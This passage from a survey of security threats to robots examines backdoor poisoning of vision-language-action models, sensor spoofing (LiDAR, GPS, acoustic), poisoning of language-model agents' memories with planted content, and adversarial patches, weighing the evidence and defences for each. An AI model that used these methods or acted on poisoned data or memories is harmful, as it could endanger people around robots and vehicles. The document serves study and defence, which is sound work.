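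### Replacing the whole task

Making a robot arm carry out a different task from start to finish is more useful to an attacker than making it drop things, but it is also harder. Li, Zhao and colleagues attempted this with an attack called BackdoorVLA. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by adding a trigger object to the images and a trigger phrase to the instruction, and by replacing the recorded actions with a complete sequence for another task. They counted a trial as a success only if the robot reproduced that sequence when both triggers were present.

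The table sets their results beside those for the gripper attack. All figures are percentages.

| Attacker's goal | Model | Tasks | Data poisoned | Trigger | Attack success with trigger | Task success without trigger | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gripper | OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 0.31 | red circle | 98.7 | 99.2 (relative to clean model) | simulator |
| Open gripper | OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 0.31 | added word | 31.2 | 98.7 (relative to clean model) | simulator |
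| Open gripper | π0-fast | three tabletop tasks | 4 | blue cube | 20 | – | laboratory arm |
| Full sequence | OpenVLA | four LIBERO suites | 4 | object and phrase | 75.4 | 87.6 | simulator |
| Full sequence | SpatialVLA | four LIBERO suites | 4 | object and phrase | 51.6 | 61.0 | simulator |
| Full sequence | π0-fast | four LIBERO suites | 4 | object and phrase | 48.2 | 75.5 | simulator |
| Full sequence | π0-fast | tabletop tasks | 4 | blue cube and phrase | 50 | 60 | laboratory arm |

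Attack success varied widely between suites. Across the three models, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time on LIBERO-Object but only 28.1% on LIBERO-10, which has varied tasks and few demonstrations of each. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, raising the poisoned share from 2% to 10% increased success from 7.8% to 49.4%. Elsewhere, a larger poisoned share didn't always increase success. The measurements also look noisy. For π0-fast at 4%, the paper gives an average of 48.2% in one place and 43.2% in another.

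Longer training also weakened the attack after a certain point, which Li, Zhao and colleagues attributed to the growing influence of the clean data. They chose training lengths that balanced attack success against cost. A real attacker who contributed poisoned recordings could not choose the training length, so the simulator figures somewhat overstate the attack's success.

The two papers seem to disagree about which trigger works best. Li, Zhao and colleagues got 66.7% with the phrase alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both, whereas Xu, Li and colleagues found the visual trigger much more reliable. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because words also worked perfectly in DropVLA when 5% of the data was poisoned, close to the 4% that Li, Zhao and colleagues used. Their visual trigger was also harder to learn, since it was a container standing somewhere in the scene,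 while DropVLA used a circle that was always in the same corner of the picture.

That may also explain the results on the real arm. Opening the gripper ought to be easier than completing a sequence, yet it succeeded 20% of the time against 50%. The second attack had a phrase as well as a cube, and the phrase doesn't move when the camera does. An attack success rate of 50% is also high for an arm that finishes only 60% of its normal tasks, because clumsiness spoils the attacker's task as readily as the owner's. (Li, Zhao and colleagues report a 20% result of their own for an early version of the gripper attack, with the same arm, model and number of trials. The two papers share authors, and this is probably one experiment reported twice, so it shouldn't count as a replication.)

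### When every recorded action looks right

Both of these attacks put wrong actions into the data, so anyone watching a poisoned recording alongside its commands could see that "open" makes no sense halfway to the plate. Other attacks leave far fewer visible signs.

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) changes the actions in the training data slightly and smoothly. The attack exploits the time within an action chunk when the robot moves without using new camera images. Many VLA models output each movement as a change from the last position, so small offsets in the same direction add up before the robot can use the next image to correct them. Li, Yin and colleagues explain that the added drift starts and ends with zero velocity and zero acceleration, so a physics-based monitor has no jerk to detect. With under 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 93.2% of simulated LIBERO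 trials, and the robot still completed 95.3% of tasks without the trigger.

Clean-action poisoning leaves every action label correct and exploits the sequence of actions instead. Li, Yin and colleagues describe a 2025 backdoor of this kind that adds tiny disturbances or brief pauses to the demonstrations. Each is harmless on its own, and each recorded action is a reasonable response to what the camera shows at that moment, but together the disturbances or pauses lead the robot into positions from which the task fails.

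As a hypothetical example, suppose the trigger adds an error of 1 mm to each of 20 chunks, which is too small for anyone reviewing the recordings one action at a time to object to. If the robot removes a fifth of its accumulated error each time it looks, the total never exceeds 5 mm and the arm still grasps the cup. But errors can compound in a closed loop. If the accumulated error instead grows by a tenth with every chunk, the hand is 57 mm off after 20 chunks and misses the cup.

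There is less evidence for the clean-action backdoor than for the others. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as tested only in simulation, but the paper's table is not quite reliable on this point, because it lists DropVLA and AttackVLA the same way and both include trials on a Franka arm. The mechanism is plausible and follows from how closed loops behave. However, the attack aims to make the task fail, and steering a robot to a chosen goal through correct-looking actions would be much harder.

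### Many robots training one model

Federated learning trains a model without the developer collecting all the recordings in one place. Each robot in a fleet trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a server. The server averages the changes from all the robots and sends back a new shared model, then the process repeats. Companies like this arrangement because video of people's homes never leaves the building.

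In federated learning, no one can inspect the robots' training data. An attacker can poison one household robot's local training set by staging events in front of it with the trigger in view. The robot's update then carries the backdoor to the server as a long list of numbers.

Averaging dilutes a single robot's influence, but the linear policy shows that this may not be enough. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots has one poisoned member and no penalty on large weights. The poisoned robot sets *v* to 10 cm in each round. The other 99 never encounter the trigger, so their training leaves *v* unchanged. The shared *v* is 1 mm after the first round and 6.3 cm after 100 rounds.

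With the penalty restored, the 99 clean robots push *v* back to zero every round, and the shared value stays just under 1 mm indefinitely. Real networks should fall between these cases, depending on how much the clean updates disturb the weights that carry the backdoor. The experiments with OpenVLA and π0-fast described above all trained a single model centrally, so their percentages don't apply to a fleet.

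A server can defend itself by taking the median of the updates for each weight, or by discarding the updates furthest from the rest. In the example, the median of *v* is zero, so the backdoor disappears. But updates can also differ for good reasons. A robot in a home with a wheelchair user may have learned something valuable that the other 99 have not, and the median discards that too. Some federated systems also encrypt individual updates so that the server learns only their sum, which protects the households but prevents the server from looking for outliers.

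An attacker who has taken over a robot's software can do more than poison its data. For example, the attacker can multiply the robot's model update so that averaging it with other updates does not dilute its effect. This is a platform attack because it requires breaking into the robot's computer.

### Defences before training

A provenance record lists who made each recording, when and on which robot, and a cryptographic fingerprint reveals any later change to the file. Liu, Guo and colleagues call for such records because good performance on clean tasks doesn't rule out a backdoor. But like a digital signature on a model, the fingerprint doesn't help if the recording was already poisoned when the contributor uploaded it. If someone later discovers the attack, the developer can use the record to remove everything from that contributor and retrain the model.

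Unlike a mislabelled photograph, a robot recording contains later evidence that can be checked against each command. In the DropVLA data, the altered command opens the gripper, but the frames that follow come from the original demonstration and show it still holding the object. A program that compared commands with later joint readings and images should detect the mismatch. It should also detect the BackdoorVLA recordings, which, as Li, Zhao and colleagues describe them, pair one task's images with another task's movements. Neither paper tests such a check. An attacker could evade it by recording a real arm dropping an object, which takes more effort but isn't difficult when one demonstration may be enough.

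The best-known statistical filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, were designed for image classifiers. They take all the training images with the same label, compare the numbers the network computes for each image, and look for a small group that differs from the rest. Among images labeled "speed limit", for example, real speed-limit signs form one group and mislabeled stop signs with a sticker form another. Robot movements have no labels to sort by. The seven numbers for the Franka arm vary continuously, and two good demonstrations of one task can differ at every step. The outliers also include recordings that a developer wants to keep, such as an operator fumbling a cup and recovering.

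Xu, Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a filter suited to robots. It would give less weight to demonstrations that are rare or nearly duplicate each other and that contain unusually many safety-critical actions at critical moments. Its practical value would depend on the number of false alarms. If it flagged 5% of clean recordings, someone would have to watch about 22 of them to find the one bad demonstration in LIBERO-Spatial, which would take an afternoon. In a collection of a million demonstrations, they would have to watch 50,000. The filter would probably miss the clean-action backdoor altogether, since that attack contains no suspicious actions to count.

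### Defences after training

If poisoned data has got into the training set, the developer can still search the trained model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, another method for image classifiers, computes, for each possible label, the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image. If one label's patch is much smaller than the others, that suggests a backdoor. The method could be adapted to the gripper attack, because "open" and "closed" are very nearly labels. For BackdoorVLA, the developer would have to guess a whole sequence of movements, and there are far too many possible sequences to try.

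Finding a patch that disrupts a robot is weak evidence of poisoning and can lead to false alarms, because adversarial patches also work on models nobody has poisoned. Two of the adversarial attacks that Li, Zhao and colleagues tried on OpenVLA made the simulated robot fail in every trial without any backdoor.

An easier way to search for a trigger is to put objects and marks in front of the robot and see what it does. In DropVLA, the trigger's shape, size and opacity hardly affected the backdoor, but its position decided whether it worked at all. A tester should therefore try a few simple marks in many places, at the moments when a wrong action would do harm. Xu, Li and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of test around critical moments. The trigger in *State Backdoor* is the arm's starting pose, which no arrangement of objects would reveal, so the tester would have to vary that pose as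 well.

In the linear example, retraining on clean data does little to remove the backdoor. Clean samples have *t* = 0, so only the penalty shrinks *v*. Shared weights make forgetting more likely in a real network, but the published evidence conflicts. *BadVLA* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that its backdoor withstands fine-tuning, while *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that the same backdoor collapses after ordinary clean fine-tuning. BadVLA's attacker controls part of the training, so neither result transfers directly to an attacker who can only supply data. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether retraining removed the backdoor, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

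Fine-pruning, also developed for classifiers, deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, then retrains the rest. It would work perfectly on the linear policy, where *v* has no effect on clean inputs. In a robot, parts that are idle during ordinary tests may be the ones that handle a slipping cup or a hand in the way. Pruning them to prevent a hypothetical attack could cause an accident, and again the standard tests wouldn't show the problem.

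The remaining option is to stop the backdoor while the robot is running. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested several input filters on a backdoored OpenVLA in simulation. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 75.4% of the time. Random smoothing, a method from image classification that adds noise to the picture, left the rate at 75.6%, as one might expect, since the trigger is a solid object that remains recognisable through noise. Slightly scrambling the text, a defence against chatbot jailbreaks, also gave 75.6%. Asking a separate language model to spot suspicious instructions reduced the rate to 54.7%. Adding a protective sentence before each instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then also failed at all its normal tasks.

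*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a run-time defence specifically for backdoors in VLA models. Xu, Li and colleagues suggest a simpler defence for the gripper. Before carrying out an "open" command, the system would check whether the robot's state and the forces on the hand are consistent with a release, and delay the command if they aren't. The check depends only on the action, so it would apply equally whether the trigger was a circle, a cube or a pose. It has to happen before the motor acts, since the gripper in the simulator began to open 7 to 9 milliseconds after the circle appeared. It would not stop a BackdoorVLA attack that ends with the arm setting food down gently on the wrong plate.

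A robot carrying a full cup can't respond to a suspected attack just by withholding its output, as a classifier can, because it still has to do something with the cup, and stopping abruptly may cause the spill the attacker wanted. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a defence's false stops, delay and recovery success alongside the drop in attack success.

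## Data: spoofed sensors, altered maps and false memories

An attacker can feed a robot false information without touching its training data. A deployed robot acts on current sensor readings, and often on maps and notes it stored earlier, any of which can be false even when the robot's policy is sound.

Sensor spoofing works because the false signal arrives through the same physical channel as real ones, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. Unlike an adversarial example, it can fool even a perfect model. Such a model would still recognise a cup with a strange pattern printed on it, but it would stop if a spoofed distance sensor showed a wall two metres ahead and no other data contradicted the reading. Better training can therefore help against adversarial examples, but not against a false reading that nothing contradicts.

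*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) points out that satellite spoofing acts on the radio signal, so the attacker needs no access to the policy or its parameters. The attacker also doesn't need access to the robot's internal network, unlike someone forging messages on that network.

### Lasers against LiDAR

A LiDAR calculates the distance to an object from the delay of the laser echo:

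$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between firing and echo. The echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away returns after about 267 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from somewhere else arrives after 133 nanoseconds, the sensor can report an object at 20 metres. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, explain that a basic receiver can't distinguish such light from a genuine echo.

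Attackers can send false pulses to a lidar sensor to inject objects or remove them. Injection adds points that form an object, such as a wall across the road, and requires pulses that match the sensor's scanning pattern. Removal floods the receiver with pulses that hide the real echoes, which requires much less precise timing. However, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the remaining points are nearly random noise, with almost nothing left from which to recover the scene.

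*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic demonstration. Earlier physical attacks had worked from 15 metres at most, on vehicles moving no faster than 5 km/h. This team built a roadside laser system that found and tracked a LiDAR on a real car from 110 metres away, with the car moving at up to 60 km/h. The equipment was custom-made and, by their account, costly. A person drove the car along a private test road while the team used the laser to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

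They tested two commercial sensors this way. The Hesai AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, so it varies its pulses and accepts only echoes that match. They used the simpler flooding attack on the Livox Horizon. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
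|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The Horizon result is strong because at 20 to 30 metres the software always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never found them with it. Braking from 60 km/h takes 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects someone at that distance has little or no room to stop. The AT128 result is weaker at 20 to 30 metres, where the attack's 50% success rate is no higher than the software's ordinary failure rate and so doesn't show that the laser had any effect.

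These runs measured only what the software detected. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues let Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, control a small autonomous vehicle with an older LiDAR. Under attack at 5 km/h, the vehicle crashed into an inflatable car that it had stopped for when there was no attack. At 15 km/h, the attack made it stop in front of a wall that didn't exist. The researchers did not combine the two tests by attacking a car that was driving itself at 60 km/h.

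Many newer sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats injection because the attacker can't predict when a false echo should arrive. Fingerprinting also defeats most simple flooding, but the AT128 attack got around it by sending more pulses while the sensor was scanning the pedestrian, so that some matched the fingerprint by chance. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. Stronger fingerprints require extra pulses, and the added laser power could harm people's eyes.

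Nonaka and colleagues built a prototype chip that checks the relative strength of two pulses as well as the interval between them. With this check, 73% of measurements of a scene with a pedestrian at 40 metres survived a flooding attack, compared with none without it. However, they worked indoors and applied the check to recorded data. The chip also cannot yet stop an attacker who relays the chip's own pulses, because these would have the right relative strength and interval.

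### Moving the robot on its own map

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The robot lines up each new scan with earlier scans or a stored map, and estimates its own movement from the best fit. False points can skew that fit. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used false points against real ground vehicles and caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres in three positioning programs. They cite 0.29 metres as the distance a car on a local road can drift before it touches the lane line. The programs used LiDAR alone. The attack worked best in open places, where the few useful landmarks all lay in one direction.

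*D-SLAMSpoof*, the follow-up by Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), extended the attack to streets and indoor spaces full of landmarks. It injects a false wall that repeatedly moves towards or away from the robot. In simulated attacks on recorded drives, it caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still.

The error depended heavily on the wall's speed, because positioning programs discard points that seem to have jumped too far between scans. With the limit for a jump set at 1 metre, the error was largest when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second, and halving the limit lowered that speed to 4.9 metres per second. At ten scans a second, a wall moving at these speeds shifts 0.98 and 0.49 metres between scans, respectively, just inside each limit.

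In an indoor physical test, the attack succeeded nearly every time against all three programs. The target was an older LiDAR on a recording rig. The 100 trials were repeated runs of the software with different random starts, so they are weak evidence of how reliably someone could repeat the laser attack itself. The same Keio University laboratory also contributed to the high-speed car test and the prototype chip. Other groups have shown that lasers can remove objects from sensor data at short range, but outside replication would make the more striking results more convincing.

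### Counterfeit satellites

A satellite receiver works out its position from the times at which signals arrive from several satellites. A 100-nanosecond error in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 30 metres. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that civilian GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker can therefore broadcast imitations that are slightly stronger than the real signals, wait for the receiver to lock onto them, and then shift their timing.

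The classic demonstration of GPS spoofing against a drone took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2012. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas at Austin team repeatedly took over the drone's navigation signals with a transmitter it had designed, according to the university's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how a signal from half a mile away made the receiver report that the drone was rising, so the drone descended.

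The drone was a real product, but its maker cautioned that it normally had a mode for flying without GPS. The team had switched that mode off because they wanted an aircraft that relied on GPS, Unmanned Systems Technology reported in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The test shows that a false signal can steer such a drone, but it doesn't show what would have happened with the non-GPS mode on.

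A learned policy does not by itself protect a drone from GPS spoofing. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) simulated a drone whose policy chose a new action every tenth of a second. False position changes of only 0.1 metres at each step altered its path around an obstacle.

Europe's Galileo system now broadcasts authentication data on its open service, which lets newer receivers that support it reject forged messages. This doesn't stop every attack, because a recorded and rebroadcast signal still contains a genuine message. It also doesn't protect a drone whose receiver never checks the data.

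Many defences for drones ignore position errors of up to 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. The *Framework* paper argues that this is often safe for a single drone but not for a swarm, where each drone adjusts to its neighbours and one small error can lead to a collision.

The drones could detect spoofing by comparing positions with one another, unless the attacker shifts all the positions by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot in defences that look only at relative positions, and proposes comparing the swarm with a fixed outside reference. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for small differences between the signals each drone receives, which reveal that they all come from one nearby transmitter. These differences shrink as the transmitter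 gets farther away. For 16 drones spread over 90 metres and flying straight, the paper calculates that a check using ten seconds of data would miss the attack more than half the time if the transmitter were more than 3.4 or 5.6 kilometres away, depending on the time of day. Using a minute of data extends these limits to 7.6 or 13.8 kilometres.

### Light into cameras, sound into motion sensors

Each pixel in a camera measures how much light falls on it, up to a maximum. A bright beam aimed at the lens pushes many pixels to that maximum, erasing that part of the scene from the image. In a 2015 laboratory test, Petit and colleagues blinded a car's driver-assistance camera this way at short range. Flickering light can also leave stripes, because many cameras read an image one row at a time. Using light to add a convincing false object to the image is much harder. Cameras that handle a wider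 range of brightness tolerate more light, but they still have a maximum. Blinding is fairly easy to detect, and a robot that detects it can slow down.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, usually with a microscopic weight on springs. When the robot moves, the weight lags behind and the chip measures its displacement. Sound at the weight's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the chip may report movement while the robot is still. In 2015 a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, found that seven of the 15 gyroscope models they tested responded to sound. A drone with one of the vulnerable models crashed in all 20 trials, while another drone with a vulnerable model did not. The team used an ordinary consumer loudspeaker only about 10 centimetres from the sensor, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks from farther away. The other eight models didn't respond, so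 a robot's vulnerability depends partly on which gyroscope it uses.

Surve and colleagues list shielding, filtering and comparison with other sensors as existing defences against this kind of attack. They add that researchers usually test a defence against one type of attack at a time. An attacker who spoofs two sensors at once could defeat a defence that compares their readings.

### What averaging does to a false reading

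Robots commonly combine several sensors, and it is tempting to assume that this cancels out a false one. A small example shows how far that is true. A delivery robot has two estimates of its position along a street. The satellite receiver's estimate, *x_s*, has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The other estimate, *x_o*, comes from counting wheel turns since the last update and has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise one counts for more:

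$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_s/4 + x_o/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 0.2\,x_s + 0.8\,x_o$$

If the position calculated from the robot's wheels is correct and the satellite position is 10 metres off, the combined position is 2 metres off. Averaging removes four-fifths of the error, but a 100-metre satellite error would still shift the combined position by 20 metres.

A consistency check compares the two estimates before the robot combines them. The variance of their difference is 4 + 1 = 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24 metres. Suppose the robot ignores the satellite estimate whenever the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 6.7 metres.

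| Error in satellite position | Combined error without the check | Result of the check | Combined error with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.6 m | accepted | 0.6 m |
| 6 m | 1.2 m | accepted | 1.2 m |
| 10 m | 2 m | rejected | 0 m |
| 100 m | 20 m | rejected | 0 m |

The check rejects the largest errors, which makes them the least dangerous. The largest error that can still pass, just under 6.7 metres, moves the robot by about 1.3 metres, several times the lane margin mentioned above. A tighter threshold would help, but it would also reject more genuine readings because they are noisy. Even at three standard deviations, about one in 370 comparisons fails when the readings are genuine, so a robot that checks ten times a second would raise a false alarm every 37 seconds. At two standard deviations, it would raise one roughly every two seconds.

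Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose the robot combines its estimates once a second, then counts wheel turns from the combined position. An attacker moves the false satellite position 1 metre further away each second. The robot's estimate follows the false position, so the gap between them levels off at 5 metres and never triggers the check. After 20 seconds the robot is 16 metres from where its software places it.

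One remedy is to keep a second position estimate, based on the wheels, that the satellite never corrects. Wheels slip, so this estimate becomes less certain over time. If its variance grows by one square metre each second, the alarm threshold after *n* seconds is 3√(*n* + 4) metres. The 1-metre-a-second attack exceeds this after 13 seconds, when the robot is about 8 metres off. At 0.2 metres a second, the alarm takes 229 seconds, and the robot is 45 metres off by then. The slower attack therefore causes a larger error before it is detected, although the attacker has to sustain it for nearly four minutes.

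The moving wall in *D-SLAMSpoof* likewise did the most harm just inside the limit. Two of the three programs the attack defeated already combined LiDAR with inertial readings. *D-SLAMSpoof* proposes a defence that keeps a separate inertial estimate, compares its direction and speed with the program's, and switches to the inertial estimate alone when they disagree. In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct, and it raised an alarm in 97% of the cases where it should have. But the inertial estimate also drifts, so the robot can rely on it only during a short attack. Nagata and colleagues also say that the check is difficult to tune for an unfamiliar route.

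### Altered maps

Checking sensor readings against a stored map works only if the map is right. LiDAR spoofing misleads a robot while the attacker's laser is on, but a false wall saved in the map remains after the attacker has left and makes correct readings look wrong. The robot can detect that its scan and map disagree, but it can't tell which one to discard.

There is little experimental evidence on deliberately altered robot maps. *D-SLAMSpoof* describes earlier work by Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024), who showed that injecting random false LiDAR points during map-making could corrupt the finished map. The position errors were mainly vertical, which limits the danger to a vehicle on a road. The attacker also had to be present while the map was being made. Someone who edited the map file directly could make a far more precise change, but would first have to break into a computer.

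Liu, Chen and colleagues want maps, memories and logs to stay traceable to their source. For a map, this could mean recording which robot reported each wall and when. An operator could then require a second robot to confirm a new wall on another day before marking it as permanent, and could restore an earlier version of the map if the wall turned out to be false. This check would also delay the permanent mapping of new walls that are real.

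### False memories

Robots that plan with a language model may also keep a written memory. After a task, a program saves notes about what happened, and before a later task it searches for relevant ones and adds them to the model's input. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, writes this as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here *M_t* is the memory after session *t*, and the program *U* updates it from the session's record, *τ_t*. The search *ρ* takes the user's new request, *x_t*, and returns the notes *c_t*. The attacker in the benchmark changes only something the agent observes in one session. The altered observation enters *τ_t*, the update program may save it, and a search may return it in a later session that the attacker doesn't interfere with.

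Someone might tape a false "lift out of service" sign to an office lift. A delivery robot reads it, saves a note and takes a longer route. The sign comes down that evening, but the robot still avoids the lift a month later. This is a data attack, because the note is false but plausible, and even a perfect planner would act on it. If the note contained an instruction to the model, the attack would be prompt injection, which a later section covers.

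Attacks on an agent's long-term memory go back to AgentPoison, from 2024. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) credits AgentPoison with showing that one kind of planted memory could take control of an agent's actions. One of the agents AgentPoison attacked planned movements for a self-driving car, so this research involved robots from the start. However, AgentPoison makes the strong assumption that the attacker can write to the memory directly. Later attacks take the same indirect route as the lift sign. Zombie Agents, also described in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, used malicious web pages to get instructions saved in the memories of agents that search the web.

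*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three steps in a successful attack: the false content must survive being saved, a later search must find it, and the model must act on it. If these steps had success rates of 80%, 50% and 60%, the attack would succeed 24% of the time. Reporting only the first or second figure can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it is.

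*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two software agents and found an average success rate of 50.46%. Agents that saved and searched memories more freely were easier to attack, but selective saving is not a complete defence. *MemPoison* (2026) targets agents that summarise or rewrite notes before keeping them. It disguises its trigger as a name because language models tend to leave names unchanged.

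These recent experiments used software agents, and the percentages may not apply to robots. A robot sees the world through a camera, so false content can enter its memory only if the camera captures it and the robot's description preserves it. However, a robot's notes can lead it to move, and nobody may read a household robot's notes for months.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that defences against prompt injection missed many memory attacks, and that agents retrieve old entries without verifying where they came from. A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memory, compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and looks for outliers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that this can't work when a memory holds only facts, such as "the lift is broken", because it contains no reasoning to compare.

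Unlike most web agents, a robot can check some of its stored notes by going and looking. If each note carried its source and date, a delivery robot could respond to an old report that a lift is out of service by checking the lift, and delete the note if the doors open. But looking wouldn't confirm a note about which of two identical bottles holds drinking water. A person should approve any note that the robot's sensors can't confirm and that could hurt someone if it were wrong, before the robot relies on it.

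## Algorithms: adversarial examples

The attacks described so far feed a robot something false through its training data, sensors or memory. An algorithm attack doesn't have to. The attacker can leave a real sticker on the kitchen table, and although the camera photographs it accurately, the arm's untampered model produces the wrong movement. The picture containing the sticker is an adversarial example. (A sticker can also trigger a backdoor, but only if someone has corrupted the model beforehand.)

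### How tiny changes add up

A model receives an image as a long list of numbers, *x*, which give the brightness of each colour at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker looks for a change, *δ*, that makes the policy's output as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta),\, a\big)$$

Here *a* is the correct action, and the loss *L* measures how far the policy's output is from it. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The condition under "max" means no pixel value may change by more than *ε*. Cameras usually store 256 levels of brightness, so *ε* = 2/255 allows a change of two levels, which is very hard to see.

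There are far too many possible changes to try them all. But for small changes the loss is close to a straight-line function of the image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The gradient *g_i* is the rate at which the loss rises as the *i*-th number increases. Each *δ_i* appears in only one term of the sum, so the attacker can choose it without considering the others. The best choice is +*ε* where *g_i* is positive and −*ε* where it is negative, which gives

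$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this attack in 2014. It takes one step, uses only the signs of the gradient, and raises the loss by about *ε* times the sum of all the |*g_i*|.

A linear policy shows why such a small change can be enough. Suppose a gripper stays closed as long as a score, *s* = Σ *w_i x_i*, is above zero. There are 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises each of the others by the same amount. A single input then moves the score by less than 0.0001. But all 10,000 push it in the same direction, and the total is

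$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 0.78.$$

If the score was 0.5, the gripper opens and the cup falls.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input rises or falls by 2/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 2/255 × √10,000, or about 0.008. The noise would have to change the score by 64 standard deviations to open the gripper. The crafted change shifts the score 100 times as much as typical noise does. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so larger images give the attacker a bigger advantage. OpenVLA's images have 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, which would make the ratio 388 in a linear policy with equal-sized weights. A robot that works well with grainy images may therefore still be easy to attack.

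Real networks are not linear, and the straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as the change grows. The iterated attack takes many small steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g(x_k))\big)$$

The clip operation keeps each number within *ε* of its original value. To cause a particular wrong action, the attacker changes the input in the direction that lowers the loss for that action.

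Both versions need the gradient, so the attacker must have white-box access to some model. An attacker without access to the robot's model can craft the change on a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers.

### From pixels to stickers

Someone standing by the table can't alter every pixel by two brightness levels. They can put down an adversarial patch, which changes a small part of the image as much as they like. In the notation of Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the camera then sees

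$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot R(\delta, T).$$

The mask *M* is 1 where the patch appears and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two images element by element. *R* draws the patch *δ* after a transformation *T* moves, rotates or skews it.

The attacker doesn't know exactly how the camera will see the patch, so the optimisation maximises the average loss over many scenes and transformations:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\big[\,L(\pi_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, a)\,\big]$$

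At each optimisation step, the attacker samples different scenes and views and updates the same patch. The transformations can also include shadows, brighter lighting, motion blur and a printer's limited colour range. A patch that must work under more conditions usually has less effect under any one of them. The VLA patch studies discussed below mainly varied geometry, so success in simulation is weaker evidence that a patch would work in a dim kitchen than that it would work from an unusual camera angle.

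In the best-known early demonstration, in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The team had trained the classifier themselves, and the classifier did not control a vehicle. The attack described earlier, in which an altered speed-limit sign made Teslas accelerate in 2020, worked on a commercial product. Both attacks targeted the reading of road signs. A VLA model has no separate sign-reading step, and a patch anywhere in the camera's view can affect all its movements.

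### What the closed loop adds

The kitchen arm chooses a new movement again and again, often with the patch still in view. Suppose that a task takes 200 steps and that at each one the patch has a 1% chance of causing a fatal error, such as a dropped cup. If the steps are independent, the chance of failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

A patch that seems harmless in a test on single images could therefore ruin most tasks.

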